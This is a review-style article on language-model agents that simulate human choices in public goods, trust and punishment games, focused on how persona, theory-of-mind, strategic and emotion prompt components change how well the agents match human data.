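# Strategic and emotional components in language-model agents that simulate human social decisions

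## The games, the agents and what counts as a match

Social scientists study trust, fairness and cooperation by having people play simple games for money. Since the early 2020s, some researchers have run the same games with large language models as the players. A large language model is a program that generates a likely continuation of a given text. When it receives the rules of a game and a record of what the other players did, it will name a sum to contribute or a person to punish. Simulated players cost far less than human ones, and an experimenter can rerun them under as many conditions as needed, but they often behave unlike people. *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (Lu, Aleta and colleagues, 2024) describes an early case in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of its one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% in a meta-analysis of human experiments.

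One remedy is to ask the simulated player an extra question before it decides, such as which strategy would earn the most over the whole game, or how it feels about the current situation. The experimenter then adds the answer to the text from which the model makes its choice. The payoff question supplies explicit strategic reasoning, and the question about feelings supplies a stand-in for emotion. To judge whether either one helps, we need to know how people play these games and what would count as a match.

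### Agents and cognitive architectures

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent runs the model in a loop in which a program describes the situation, the model's answer determines an action, the action changes the situation, and the program describes the result for the next turn. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, distinguish this basic language agent from one in which the model also manages stored memories and reasons over them before acting. In a game experiment the loop is short, because the situation consists of the rules, the money and what the other players (usually agents too) have just done. The agent is the whole arrangement of model, memory and prompts (the text the program sends to the model), so two agents can use the same model and still play differently.

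Researchers describe the inside of such an agent with an older term, cognitive architecture. The idea grew out of production systems, which are sets of rules that pair conditions with actions. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who brought production systems into psychology and early AI, gave the example of a thermostat that turns on the furnace if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off. A cognitive architecture is the fixed machinery that runs a large collection of such rules. Sumers and colleagues use Soar as their example. Its working memory holds the present circumstances and goals, while separate long-term memories hold the rules, facts about the world and records of past episodes. On every cycle, Soar compares the rules' conditions with working memory, ranks the actions that the matching rules propose, and carries out the best one.

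Soar's developers aimed to build general AI agents. The aim of modelling human behaviour shaped ACT-R, another prominent architecture with a similar structure, according to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022). These aims can favour different designs, because an agent can play a game well without playing it the way people do.

Cognitive architectures became less influential in AI over the following decades. According to Sumers and colleagues, this was because the systems worked only in domains that logical statements could describe, and they needed a great many rules written in advance. Language models ease both problems. The old theory also applies to them more literally than one might expect, because production systems began as rules for rewriting strings of symbols, and a language model also turns one string into another. It receives a text X and returns X with a continuation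 Y, picking among many possible continuations by probability. Text that a designer adds to X shifts those probabilities, so it serves some of the same function as rule selection in Soar. But a model's behaviour is harder to read, because it comes from billions of numerical parameters rather than from rules that anyone can read, like the one about the furnace.

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) introduced the design that made such agents famous in *Generative Agents*. They filled a small simulated town with 25 characters, each running on a language model with a written log of experiences, a step that drew general conclusions from the log, and a step that made plans. In ablation tests, removing any of these parts made the characters less believable. Park and colleagues add that words such as "acting" and "going" are shorthand when applied to these characters. The design aimed for believability,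 as an animated film does, and had little to do with experimental data. A character can convince an onlooker without matching any measured frequency of human behaviour.

A cognitive model, in the psychologist's sense, is meant to match measured behaviour. Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, describe such a model as a hypothesis about mechanism: it takes the same inputs as a human participant, produces the same kinds of output, and is tested against human data. They represent an agent's design as a graph whose nodes are calls to a language model or a tool, and whose arrows show which outputs feed which inputs. Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, build their agents similarly, using Concordia, a software framework for social simulations.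 Each component is a separate prompt whose answer is added to the text that the agent reads before deciding. The architecture consists of the components and the order in which they feed one another. Cross and colleagues compare it to the "box-and-arrow" diagrams of cognitive psychology. The comparison is fair for structure, but labelling a component "emotion" does not guarantee that it works anything like the human process.

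### The rules of the games

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give a second player, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the first player proposes a split, and if the second rejects it, neither gets anything.

In the trust game, one player decides how much of a sum to send to another. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the recipient decides how much of the tripled amount to return. Both players can gain, but the sender risks getting nothing back.

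Third-party punishment adds an onlooker. In Cross and colleagues' version, the onlooker watches a player with $10 share none of it, and can pay $2 to remove $6 from that player's winnings. The onlooker gets no direct benefit from paying.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Public Goods*, Ledyard's (1993) survey of experiments, gives a version in which each player gets 6 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 3.

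The public goods game extends this conflict to a group. Each member divides an endowment between a private account and a common pot, and the experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it out equally, regardless of who paid in. Cross and colleagues use groups of four with 10 points each, and double the pot. A player who contributes c therefore earns 10 − c + (2 × total contributions) ÷ 4. One round can go like this:

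| What the four players do | Pot after doubling | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give 10 | 80 | 20 | – |
| Three give 10, one gives 0 | 60 | 15 | 25 |
| One gives 10, three give 0 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Nobody gives | 0 | – | 10 |

If all four players contribute everything, each doubles their money to 20 points. If one contributes nothing while the others contribute everything, the free-rider ends with 25 points and the others with 15. Each point in the pot returns half a point to the person who gave it and one and a half points to the other three combined. Economists call that half point the marginal per capita return, and it considerably affects how people play.

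### What self-interest predicts

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. In Ledyard's prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches alone drops from 4 to 3. Mutual cooperation is not, because a player who switches alone goes from 6 to 7. If players care only about their own earnings, the public goods game has one equilibrium, in which nobody gives anything. Giving nothing is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is a player's best choice whatever the others do, because a point is worth a whole point to a player who keeps it and only half a point to one who gives it.

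Repeating the game does not change the prediction if everyone knows which round is last. Nobody has a selfish reason to give in the final round, so giving in the round before cannot earn a reward. This reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round in turn. In the other games, a purely selfish dictator keeps everything, and a selfish onlooker never pays to punish. A selfish responder in the ultimatum game accepts any positive offer, so the proposer offers as little as possible. In a single trust game, the recipient returns nothing, and the sender, foreseeing this, sends nothing.

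Level-k models sort players by how many steps of reasoning about others they take, rather than assuming that everyone reasons all the way to equilibrium. A level-0 player does not strategise, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level-1 players, and so on. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) applies the idea to a guessing game in which everyone names a number from 0 to 100 and the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 guesses average 50, level-1 players should guess about 33 and level-2 players about 22. Repeating the steps indefinitely leads to 0, the Nash equilibrium. People's first guesses cluster near 37, which suggests that they take one or two steps.

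Level-k is less informative about public goods games. Giving nothing is the best reply to whatever others do, so a selfish player needs only one step of reasoning to reach zero. If people with any strategic sense still contribute, shallow reasoning cannot fully explain their choices, and something like fairness, a wish to match others or misunderstanding must also play a part.

### What people do

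Ledyard found that people in a single round of a public goods game typically give 40% to 60% of what would be best for the group, though some give everything and some give nothing. In experiments by Isaac, Walker and Thomas that Ledyard reports, average contributions fell from 51% of the endowment in the first round to 37% in the tenth.

That average combines two different patterns. Contributions fell from 43% to 17% when each token in the pot returned 0.3 to its giver, but only from 60% to 57% when it returned 0.75. Contributions usually decline, but not always, so the proper benchmark for an agent is human data from the same game with the same payoffs.

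Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, tried to explain the decline in contributions. They had 140 students in Zurich fill in a table stating how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the rest of their group. The students also played ten rounds, in groups that changed each round, and reported how much they expected others to give. Contributions fell in all six sessions. The tables showed that 55% of the students were conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more, and 23% were free riders, who give nothing whatever the others do. Another 12% raised their contributions up to a point as others gave more, then lowered them, and the other 10% fitted no type.

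Contributions can decline even without free riders, because most conditional cooperators give a little less than they expect the group to give. Suppose everyone expects an average of 10 tokens and gives 8. After seeing the result, people lower their expectations part of the way towards 8 and then give somewhat less than the new figure. In Fischbacher and Gächter's simulations, this process alone produces the decline. An older explanation, that players learn that free riding earns them more, fits less well with an experiment by James Andreoni in which contributions recovered after a restart.

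People continue to differ in how much they contribute even as the average falls. *Empirically testing a relationship between cooperation and the prime numbers* re-examines data from 27 rounds in which the average contribution fell from 6.53 tokens to 1.07 and the median reached zero by the third round, yet 21% of participants still gave something at the end. *The Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a brain-stimulation study, also found a mix of types, with 53.6% conditional cooperators and 21.4% free riders in the group that received only sham stimulation. A population of agents that all contributed the human average would match that average but miss these differences.

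People also pay to punish unfair or uncooperative behavior. In Fehr and Fischbacher's experiments in *Third Party Punishment and Social Norms*, almost two-thirds of onlookers punished an unfair division, and they punished more when the division was more unequal. Up to roughly 60% punished someone who had failed to cooperate. People who had lost money by the violation punished much more strongly than onlookers did. In a 40-round human experiment reported in *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, contributions rose when players could pay to punish one another. Without any sanction, contributions fell, rebounded about halfway through, and fell again.

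Rejecting an ultimatum offer is another way of paying to punish. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offer 40% of the money on average and that responders reject 16% of offers. These averages don't hold for every population. Among the Kenyan farmers described in CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, almost half rejected an offer of 30%. In the dictator game, where the recipient can't reject the offer, dictators give away about 28% on average, and roughly a third of them keep everything.

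Procedure also affects how much people send in the trust game. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that the amount depends on whether the experimenter pays everyone or only a random selection, and on whether the partner is simulated. A single number for "human trust" is therefore a poor target unless the protocol is specified.

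### Why payoffs and emotions both belong in the picture

The evidence that payoffs affect behaviour is strong, because experimenters have changed payoffs and seen behaviour change. In the experiments by Isaac, Walker and Thomas, raising the marginal return from 0.3 to 0.75 increased average contributions from 26% to 58%. Oosterbeek and colleagues found fewer rejections when more money was at stake. Ultimatum proposers also offer more than dictators give, which seems to be at least partly because a proposer who offers too little may end up with nothing.

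The human evidence on emotions is thinner and harder to interpret. Fehr and Fischbacher's questionnaires fit the view that fairness motives and negative emotions drive third-party punishment, but they record only what people report feeling and do not manipulate those feelings. *Incidental Emotions and Cooperation in a Public Goods Game* manipulated emotions by putting participants into a happy, fearful, disgusted or neutral state. The researchers expected happiness to raise contributions and the two negative states to lower them. The groups did not differ at first, but by the final rounds the neutral group was giving significantly more than all the others, including the happy one. Over the whole game, the neutral group averaged 12.7 tokens, against about 10 for each emotional group. Emotions can therefore change how much people cooperate, even when happiness does not make them more generous.

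Risk aversion, the preference for a sure amount over a gamble with an equal or higher average payoff, may also influence contributions, because a contributor gambles on what others will do. Ledyard's 1993 survey listed it among the factors whose effect on contributions nobody seemed to have measured. So a designer who adds an emotional component to an agent has less human evidence to build on than one who adds payoff reasoning.

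### Four kinds of match

Fidelity, or how closely agents match people, has at least four parts: direction, size, spread and process. Experiments often test only the direction of an effect. Cross and colleagues count an architecture as validated when its agents show a statistically significant effect in the same direction as in people.

Their trust results show how much that criterion leaves open. In a human experiment by Jordan and colleagues (2016), players sent 61.9% of their money to someone who had earlier paid to punish selfishness and 45.5% to someone who had not. Cross and colleagues ran the experiment with agents that had a persona (a description of background and character) and a theory-of-mind component, which reasons about what the other player is like and will do. These agents sent 50.0% and 41.0%. Like the human players, they sent more to the punisher, but the difference was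 9.00 percentage points, a little over half the human difference of 16.46.

The agents are much further off on spread. The standard deviation of the amounts sent to punishers, which measures how widely choices vary around their average, was 37.39 in people and 12.79 in the agents. On a scale from 0 to 100, the human figure means that many people sent nearly everything or nearly nothing, while the agents clustered near the middle. Too little spread can even help agents pass the directional test, because a gap of a given size is easier to detect when choices vary less.

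Teo therefore compares whole distributions, using statistics that measure how far apart two sets of choices are at every point, not just on average. The agents ran on Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, under 360 combinations of settings. Raising the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, widened the range of choices and so reproduced some of the human spread. But random variation around one way of playing differs from a mix of free riders and conditional cooperators, even when both produce the same standard deviation.

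That difference concerns how players arrive at their choices. Human players revise their expectations after each round and give a bit less than they expect of others. Teo's agents showed no sign of doing this. Their contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size, and announcing the last round did not make them defect. The largest of these models had 32 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about today's strongest ones, but it does show why a similar spread is not enough for a match. A declining curve would not be enough either, because an agent prompted to lose a little patience every round could reproduce the human curve without forming any expectations. Human contributions recover when the game is restarted, as Andreoni found, but the impatient agent's might keep falling.

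## How a component's answer enters an agent's decision

Cross and colleagues built their agents with Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*.

### From observation to action

Concordia's structure is based on tabletop role-playing games, with the agents as players and a program called the Game Master running the world. The Game Master sends each agent a description of what it can see, works out the results of the agents' actions, and tracks quantities such as money so that no agent spends more than it has. Everything it sends an agent is stored in that agent's memory as ordinary English sentences.

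Each component then sends the model a question along with material from memory, and stores the answer as a short text. The program joins these texts, adds a final question about what the agent will do, and calls the model once more. The reply is the agent's action. The Game Master reads it and updates the money, and the cycle starts again.

A small amount of text can change an agent's decision. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who sees an apple and a banana. If her memory supplies that she is hungry and likes apples, the model will probably continue with Alice eating the apple. If it also supplies a friend's request to save the apple for him, she will probably eat the banana. Now suppose the designer adds a component, in this case a question about how long it is until Alice's next meal,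 and the answer is that she has a feast in an hour. Alice may then eat nothing.

Cross and colleagues write the process as two sampling steps. In the first, each component produces its text:

$$z_i^{t+1} \sim p\left(\cdot \mid f^i\left(\{z_j^t : j \in \mathrm{dep}(i)\},\, m_t\right)\right)$$

The letter *i* labels a component and *t* counts the steps, so the left-hand side is component *i*'s text at the next step. The set dep(*i*) lists the components whose answers component *i* receives, and the curly brackets collect the current texts of those components, with *j* labelling each component. The formatting function *f^i* arranges these texts and the agent's memory so far, *m_t*, into a prompt. The language model *p* assigns a probability to every possible continuation of that prompt. The vertical bar means "given", the dot stands for any possible continuation, and the tilde means that the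 program draws one at random according to those probabilities.

In the second step the agent acts:

$$a_t \sim p\left(\cdot \mid f^a\left(\{z_j^t : j \in \mathrm{dep}(\mathrm{action})\}\right)\right)$$

Here *a_t* is the action, dep(action) is the set of components that feed the decision, and *f^a* joins their texts into the final prompt. The same model generates the output in both steps. The only real difference, as Vezhnevets and colleagues point out, is that the Game Master treats the second output as the agent's action.

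Memory does not appear in the second equation, so anything the agent remembers can affect the decision only through a component. Little should be lost in these experiments, because one component passes on a list of everything the agent has observed, followed by a summary. To test whether a component matters, Cross and colleagues add it to the set dep(action) or remove it, and keep the rest of the experiment the same.

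Neither equation contains a weight that sets how much a strategic thought counts against an emotional one. An economist who thinks that people care about both money and fairness can give each motive a coefficient and estimate it from data. In a Concordia agent of this kind, the balance depends on how the model processes both thoughts in its final call, which nobody specified.

### What the components ask

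Every agent in the study has a base of three parts: the summary of observations, an assessment of the current situation, and the decision, for which the model is told to think step by step about what the named character will decide. Cross and colleagues tested four additions to this base.

| Component | What its prompt asks |
|---|---|
| Persona | After a description of the character, "your approach to trust and fairness in economic decisions", as against maximising your own payoff |
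| Theory of mind | "What kind of person are they and how might they respond?" |
| Strategic reflection | "What's the best strategy for maximizing your long-term earnings in this game?" |
| Emotion reflection | "How are you feeling emotionally about the current situation?" |

The wording of the prompts varies between games, and the strategic prompt varies most. In the trust game it is a single line about the best strategy for reward. In the public goods game it is a paragraph that includes the instruction "Focus on selfishly maximizing your own earnings" and tells the agent to learn from the most successful players. The emotion prompt is one sentence in every game. Cross and colleagues meant it to capture risk aversion and feelings about cooperation and defection, but it mentions neither. Comparing the two components therefore partly means comparing a detailed instruction with a vague one.

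Cross and colleagues had another language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, write 40 personas, each with an occupation, a background and some traits. For example, Grace Okonjo directs a non-profit and is altruistic and optimistic about human nature, while James Miller is a ruthless corporate executive who cares only about personal gain. In the trust game, the prompt also includes each character's "cooperation tendency", so a good part of the behaviour that the experiment measures comes from the prompt itself.

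### One decision, step by step

Ruth, an invented player, is a 58-year-old bus driver who is careful with money but believes in fair dealing. She is the sender in a trust game and can send up to $10 to Sam, the recipient. She learns that in an earlier round Sam paid $2 to punish a stranger who had shared nothing.

All of this goes into Ruth's memory. The situation component might answer that Ruth has to choose how much to risk on someone who is free to keep everything. The persona component might answer that she likes to be fair but hates being taken for a fool. The theory-of-mind component might answer that Sam gave up money over an injustice to somebody else, so he will probably return a decent share. The program joins these answers and adds the question of what Ruth will decide. A likely continuation is that she sends $6. That triples to $18, and if Sam returns half, Ruth finishes with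 $13.

Without the theory-of-mind component, Sam's earlier punishment would still be in the prompt as one fact in a list, but the model would have to infer on its own that it bears on how Sam will treat Ruth. A strategic component might add that sending money is profitable if Sam returns more than a third of the tripled sum. This could raise or lower the amount sent, depending on how much the model predicts Sam will return. An emotion component might add that Ruth feels nervous but hopeful. It is much less clear how this should change the $6, since nothing in the prompt relates those feelings to an amount of money.

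### Appropriateness and consequences

Concordia's questions come from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, who proposed that people generally act as though they had asked themselves what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. March and Olsen called this the logic of appropriateness. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) turns it into a procedure in which the model answers the first two questions and both answers go into the prompt for the third. Ruth's situation, persona and decision components follow this pattern closely.

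March and Olsen contrasted the logic of appropriateness with a logic of consequence, in which people list their options, work out what would follow from each, and pick the one with the highest expected value. Economists usually start from the logic of consequence. In their 2026 paper, Leibo and colleagues argue that people learn to treat this kind of calculation as appropriate in certain settings, and that a theory of behaviour need not assume a built-in drive to maximise. They accept that incentives affect behaviour, but defend their account on the grounds that it is simpler. Economists could reasonably reply that a theory containing a trained language model is not obviously simple.

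Whoever is right about people, strategic reflection adds a question about consequences to an agent designed around appropriateness, and the answer is just more text for the model to read. The agent does not search through possible futures for the most profitable one. Vezhnevets and colleagues say of their agents that "there is no utility function under the hood", though an agent may look rational if prompted to play an economist. So when the strategic component's answer is that Ruth should send everything, the model still has to predict what a cautious bus driver would do after having that thought, and she might ignore it.

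### Replicating third-party punishment

The first experiment that Cross and colleagues tried to reproduce concerns why an onlooker would pay to punish someone who has not harmed them. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, proposed that punishing can signal that the punisher is trustworthy. In their model, people differ in how much they gain from being trustworthy, and those who gain most also find punishment less costly on balance, so an observer can reasonably infer trustworthiness from punishment. As the model predicts, their human participants sent more money to punishers than to non-punishers, and punishers returned a larger share of what they received.

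In the agents' version, the onlooker, or "signaller", decides whether to punish a player who shared nothing. A new player, the "chooser", learns what the signaller did and then plays a trust game with the signaller, who receives the tripled money. The underlying model was GPT-4o.

Cross and colleagues began with base agents, all of which punished. They were already running the model at a fairly high temperature of 1.0, so random sampling was clearly not going to produce variety. The uniformity also kept the experiment from going further, because there were no non-punishers for the chooser to trust less.

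Personas fixed that, since some characters now punished and others didn't. But the choosers treated the two groups almost identically. Cross and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and found that choosers settled on the same level of trust whatever the signaller had done. Punishers received more than non-punishers only after the researchers added the theory-of-mind component. The table gives average percentages, with standard deviations in brackets.

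| | People | Personas only | Personas and theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to punishers | 61.9 (37.4) | 48.5 (17.1) | 50.0 (12.8) |
| Sent to non-punishers | 45.5 (38.2) | 48.0 (18.8) | 41.0 (15.7) |
| Returned by punishers | 45.3 (22.5) | 59.0 (12.2) | 55.0 (8.9) |
| Returned by non-punishers | 36.9 (26.0) | 48.9 (13.0) | 45.0 (10.8) |

The regression coefficient for the effect of punishment on trust was 0.49 percentage points in agents with personas only, 9.00 in agents with both components, and 16.46 in people. Adding the components increased the effect mostly because choosers sent less to non-punishers, while the amount they sent to punishers hardly rose.

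Cross and colleagues ran the full architecture 400 times but the personas-only version just 100 times, and with the smaller sample, the personas-only coefficient of 0.49 has a standard error of 3.80. The gap between the two architectures, which is attributed to theory of mind, is roughly two standard errors, barely enough to be significant by the usual threshold. Two further architectures provide better evidence. Both kept personas and theory of mind and added a third component. The coefficient was 8.35 with strategic reflection and 10.22 with emotion reflection. Theory of mind therefore seems to produce the effect, and neither of the other additions seems to change it much in this game.

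It is less certain that reasoning about another mind caused the effect. The theory-of-mind prompt includes the instruction "Consider their past actions", and the signaller's punishment decision is the main past action a chooser knows about, so the prompt directs the model to the fact that the experimenters varied. Cross and colleagues conclude that the agent must explicitly model its partner for punishment to lead to trust. That conclusion would need a control in which a prompt of similar length has the agent reread the record without asking what sort of person the partner is.

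The agents also reproduced the other human finding, that punishers are more trustworthy, with or without theory of mind. Punishers returned about 10 percentage points more than non-punishers, compared with 8.41 in people. Cross and colleagues take this as a sign of consistent character across situations. That's a fair description, but the consistency comes from the persona text, which goes into both decisions and includes the cooperation tendency. An agent described as cooperative therefore has the same reason to punish selfishness and to return money. The individual differences on which Jordan and colleagues built their theory are present in these agents because someone wrote them into the personas.

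The agents were also too generous. Their non-punishers returned about as much as human punishers did.

The agents' choices had a narrow spread in both the amounts sent and the amounts returned. The spread stayed narrow even with forty personas ranging from a selfless charity director to a ruthless executive, and adding theory of mind narrowed it further. For amounts sent to punishers, the standard deviation fell from about 17 to 13, compared with 37 in people. Dividing each trust effect by the typical spread of the choices behind it gives about 0.63 for the agents and about 0.44 for people. By that measure, the agents responded to punishment more strongly than people did.

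### Adding a component only when a simpler agent fails

Cross and colleagues started with the simplest agent architecture and added a component only when the current one failed to reproduce a human result. They added personas because every agent punished, and theory of mind because choosers ignored punishment. Both findings then had the right direction and were statistically significant, so the team stopped adding components. They added strategic and emotion reflection only when the same agents fell short in a later study of gossip and exclusion.

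The rule follows advice from Vezhnevets and colleagues, who recommend the "minimal number of maximally general modeling choices" because complex models are usually brittle, and brittle models usually fail on new cases. It also ensures that each component has a role one can name. If somebody had started with all four components and obtained a good match, it would have been hard to tell which mattered.

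Cross and colleagues kept adding components until the agents reproduced the published result, so that result can't also serve as an independent test. Vezhnevets and colleagues set a higher standard, which requires human data that could not have influenced the model's parameters or its design. They also warn against just having a language model play the prisoner's dilemma, because its training data includes many papers about the game. The same concern may apply to Cross and colleagues' study, since its prompts refer to the Trust Game by name.

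Which components are necessary also depends on the model. GPT-4o needed a prompt before it connected punishment with trustworthiness. A stronger model may well make the connection unaided, and the same rule would then lead to a smaller architecture. Because the list of components can change with the model, it is not a reliable list of human faculties.

Predicting something the original experiment did not measure can avoid the circularity. Cross and colleagues ran the agents again with one change: they told signallers that their decision would stay private, and choosers never learned of it. The punishment rate fell from 64.8% to 48.9%. Cross and colleagues attribute the 16-point drop to concern for reputation and the remainder to an intrinsic wish to enforce fairness. They offer both figures as predictions for human experiments, which they have not run.

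The direction of the effect is probably right. *Audience effects on moralistic punishment* (2007) reports that people punished more when others would know about it, even if the only audience was the experimenter. *How reputation does (and does not) drive people to punish without looking* also reports more punishment when it was observable. Only the numbers are new, and there is little reason to trust them. Base agents punished every time, and the personas lowered the rate. A cast with a larger share of ruthless executives would presumably punish less, both in public and in private. The 48.9% cannot measure how much of people's punishment is intrinsic unless the 40 characters resemble some real population.

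### Other ways of connecting the parts

In the design that Cross and colleagues used, components produce descriptions and a single model call then makes the decision. A later version of Concordia builds this division into the software. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes agents with any number of context components and exactly one acting component, which gathers their outputs and returns the action. A researcher can replace the acting component without changing the rest of the agent. Since components may contain ordinary code as well as model calls, a researcher could in principle feed the same emotion reflection into a language model in one run and an explicit formula in another, and test whether the choice of decision-maker affects the action.

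Mitsopoulos, Bose and colleagues, in *Psychologically-Valid Generative Agents*, propose having a memory model from ACT-R make the decision instead of the language model. The memory model stores past situations, what the agent did in them, what happened, and how good the outcome was. For each new decision, it retrieves past cases according to how recent, frequent and similar they are, and blends them into an estimate of what each option would bring. The language model writes the agent's profile and generates its dialogue. If Ruth worked like this, her trust in Sam would depend on a weighted average of what earlier partners had returned, and one could trace exactly why she sent $6. A drawback is that someone must decide in advance which features of a situation count. The paper's results concern mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic and come from the memory model; the full combination with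 a language model was still a proposal.

Other designs leave the decision to the language model but order its steps according to a theory of human thought. Liu and colleagues describe an agent based on the Rational Speech Acts model, in which speakers choose their words by reasoning about how listeners will interpret them. One module collects advice and another drafts several things to say. Others profile the audience and simulate its reaction to each draft, and the agent recommends the draft that gets the best reaction. They also describe the Modular Agentic Planner, which has six modules based on ideas about the prefrontal cortex and does well on multi-step puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi.

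In the trust game, an agent of the speech-planning kind would consider sending $2, $6 or $10, imagine Sam's reply to each, and compare the results. In Cross and colleagues' agents, by contrast, theory of mind supplies one general paragraph about the partner before the agent considers any option. The comparison of consequences would be built into the speech-planning agent's decision procedure, so the agent could not skip it as Ruth might ignore a piece of strategic advice. This would probably make the agent a better player, but it is doubtful that it would make the agent more human, and the successes that Liu and colleagues cite are mostly about performance.

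The same change is possible for feelings. Vezhnevets and colleagues sketch how Concordia could implement psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour. One component lists the things the agent might do. Others then assess whether the agent feels positively or negatively about each option, whether most people would approve of it, and how easy it would be to carry out. With these components, Ruth would have one feeling about sending $10 and another about sending nothing. Cross and colleagues' version of emotion reflection produces a single feeling about the whole situation, so the model has to infer which option that feeling favours.

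## Payoff reasoning and emotion compared in one experiment

In their second study, Cross and colleagues had the agents that had passed the punishment test play a public goods game in which players can gossip about one another and vote to exclude someone. The agents differed from people in several ways, so the researchers added strategic reflection, emotion reflection or both, and compared each version with the same human data.

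### Gossip and exclusion among people

Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014) collected those data for *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups* from 216 people in nine laboratory sessions of 24. Participants played the public goods game in groups of four. Each player had 10 points per round, worth 2.5 cents apiece, and the experimenters doubled the points contributed to the pot. After each round, players saw what every group member had given and earned, and then moved to a new group. No two people met twice in the same game, so nobody could reward or punish an earlier partner directly.

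Each session included three versions of the game, starting with a basic one, and each version lasted six rounds. In the gossip game, at the end of a round, players could send a note about one member of their group to that person's next partners. The third game kept the notes and added a vote before every round after the first. A player who received two or more votes sat out the round and earned nothing. The other three played with a pot multiplied by 1.5 instead of 2, so contributors still got back half of each point they put in.

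People gave an average of 17.54 out of a possible 60 points in the basic game, 29.79 with gossip, and 42.89 with gossip and exclusion. Feinberg and colleagues counted a missed round as a contribution of zero. Players in the game with exclusion missed 15% of rounds, so they gave more than 8 points out of 10 on average in the rounds they played. Contributions fell from round to round in the basic and gossip games and rose in the game with exclusion.

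The notes helped players decide whom to exclude. People sent a note at more than 80% of their opportunities, and low contributors attracted more notes. Players with bad notes were more likely to be excluded at the next vote. After sitting out a round, people gave 2.86 points more than they had before it, while everyone else's contributions rose by only 0.26 over the same period.

Cross and colleagues took six effects from these results as targets for their agents. Three concern totals: people gave more with gossip than in the basic game, more with exclusion than in the basic game, and more with exclusion than with gossip alone. The other three are trends: giving fell in the basic game, fell with gossip, and rose with exclusion.

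### Why exclusion changes the incentive

If the other three members of a group give everything, a player who withholds 10 points earns 25 instead of 20, a gain of 5 points now. But if the next group votes that player out, the player earns nothing instead of the 20 points that another cooperative group would have brought. Let *p* be the amount by which withholding raises the chance of exclusion. Contributing then pays if

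$$20p > 5, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

The threshold is higher when the next group is less cooperative, because there are fewer points to lose. If everyone in it would give 4 points, a place in it is worth 14 points and *p* must exceed 5/14, or about 36%. If nobody would give anything, a place is worth only the 10 points each player starts the round with, and the threshold is 50%.

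Gossip without exclusion gives a selfish player no comparable reason to contribute. A bad note can hurt its target only by leading the next partners to give less, and selfish partners would give nothing anyway. When players know which round is last, backward induction therefore leads to zero contributions in the gossip game, as in the basic one.

Exclusion can stop this unravelling. In a last round where nobody contributes, the voters earn 10 points each whether or not the fourth player takes part, so they lose nothing by carrying out a threat to exclude someone. A player who withholds a contribution in the fifth round therefore risks losing 10 points to gain 5. As long as the notes are accurate, selfish players could keep contributing through the fifth round, though they would still have no reason to contribute in the sixth.

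Payoff reasoning alone can therefore explain why people contributed more with exclusion than with gossip, but not why they contributed more with gossip than in the basic game. Feinberg and colleagues suggest that gossip reminds people of their reputation, which tends to make them more cooperative.

### Three of six effects without either addition

Cross and colleagues ran the experiment five times using GPT-4o, with 24 agents in each run. They started with the persona and theory-of-mind components from the punishment study, which they together call the Social architecture. Their only change was to add a second question to the theory-of-mind component, about how other players would react to the agent's own decision.

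These agents gave more with gossip and with exclusion than in the basic game, and their contributions rose over the rounds with exclusion. They therefore reproduced three of the six effects. They missed the other three because their contributions did not decline in the basic game, rose in the gossip game, and were almost the same in total with gossip (35.54) and with exclusion (36.68). The agents were too generous in the basic game, where nothing rewarded generosity.

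Cross and colleagues had two hypotheses about what was missing. One was that the agents needed strategic reflection, so that they would think about how to earn the most. The other was that they needed an emotional component, to account for people's dislike of risk and their feelings when others cooperate or defect. Both were reasonable. An agent that calculates its earnings should find that free riding pays in the basic game and is dangerous when others can vote. The case for emotion is strongest in the gossip game, where Feinberg and colleagues suggest that hearing about a low contributor may make people fear exploitation and give less to protect themselves.

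### What each addition changed

The table gives the average total contribution in each game, with the standard deviation in brackets and the trend over the six rounds.

| | People | Social agents | With strategic reflection | With emotion reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 17.54 (16.28), falling | 27.35 (12.40), no clear trend | 12.54 (6.45), falling | 29.13 (10.52), rising |
| Gossip | 29.79 (16.54), falling | 35.54 (10.15), rising | 30.39 (4.33), flat | 36.76 (8.32), rising |
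| Gossip and exclusion | 42.89 (14.79), rising | 36.68 (8.22), rising | 35.76 (6.64), rising | 34.62 (8.05), rising |

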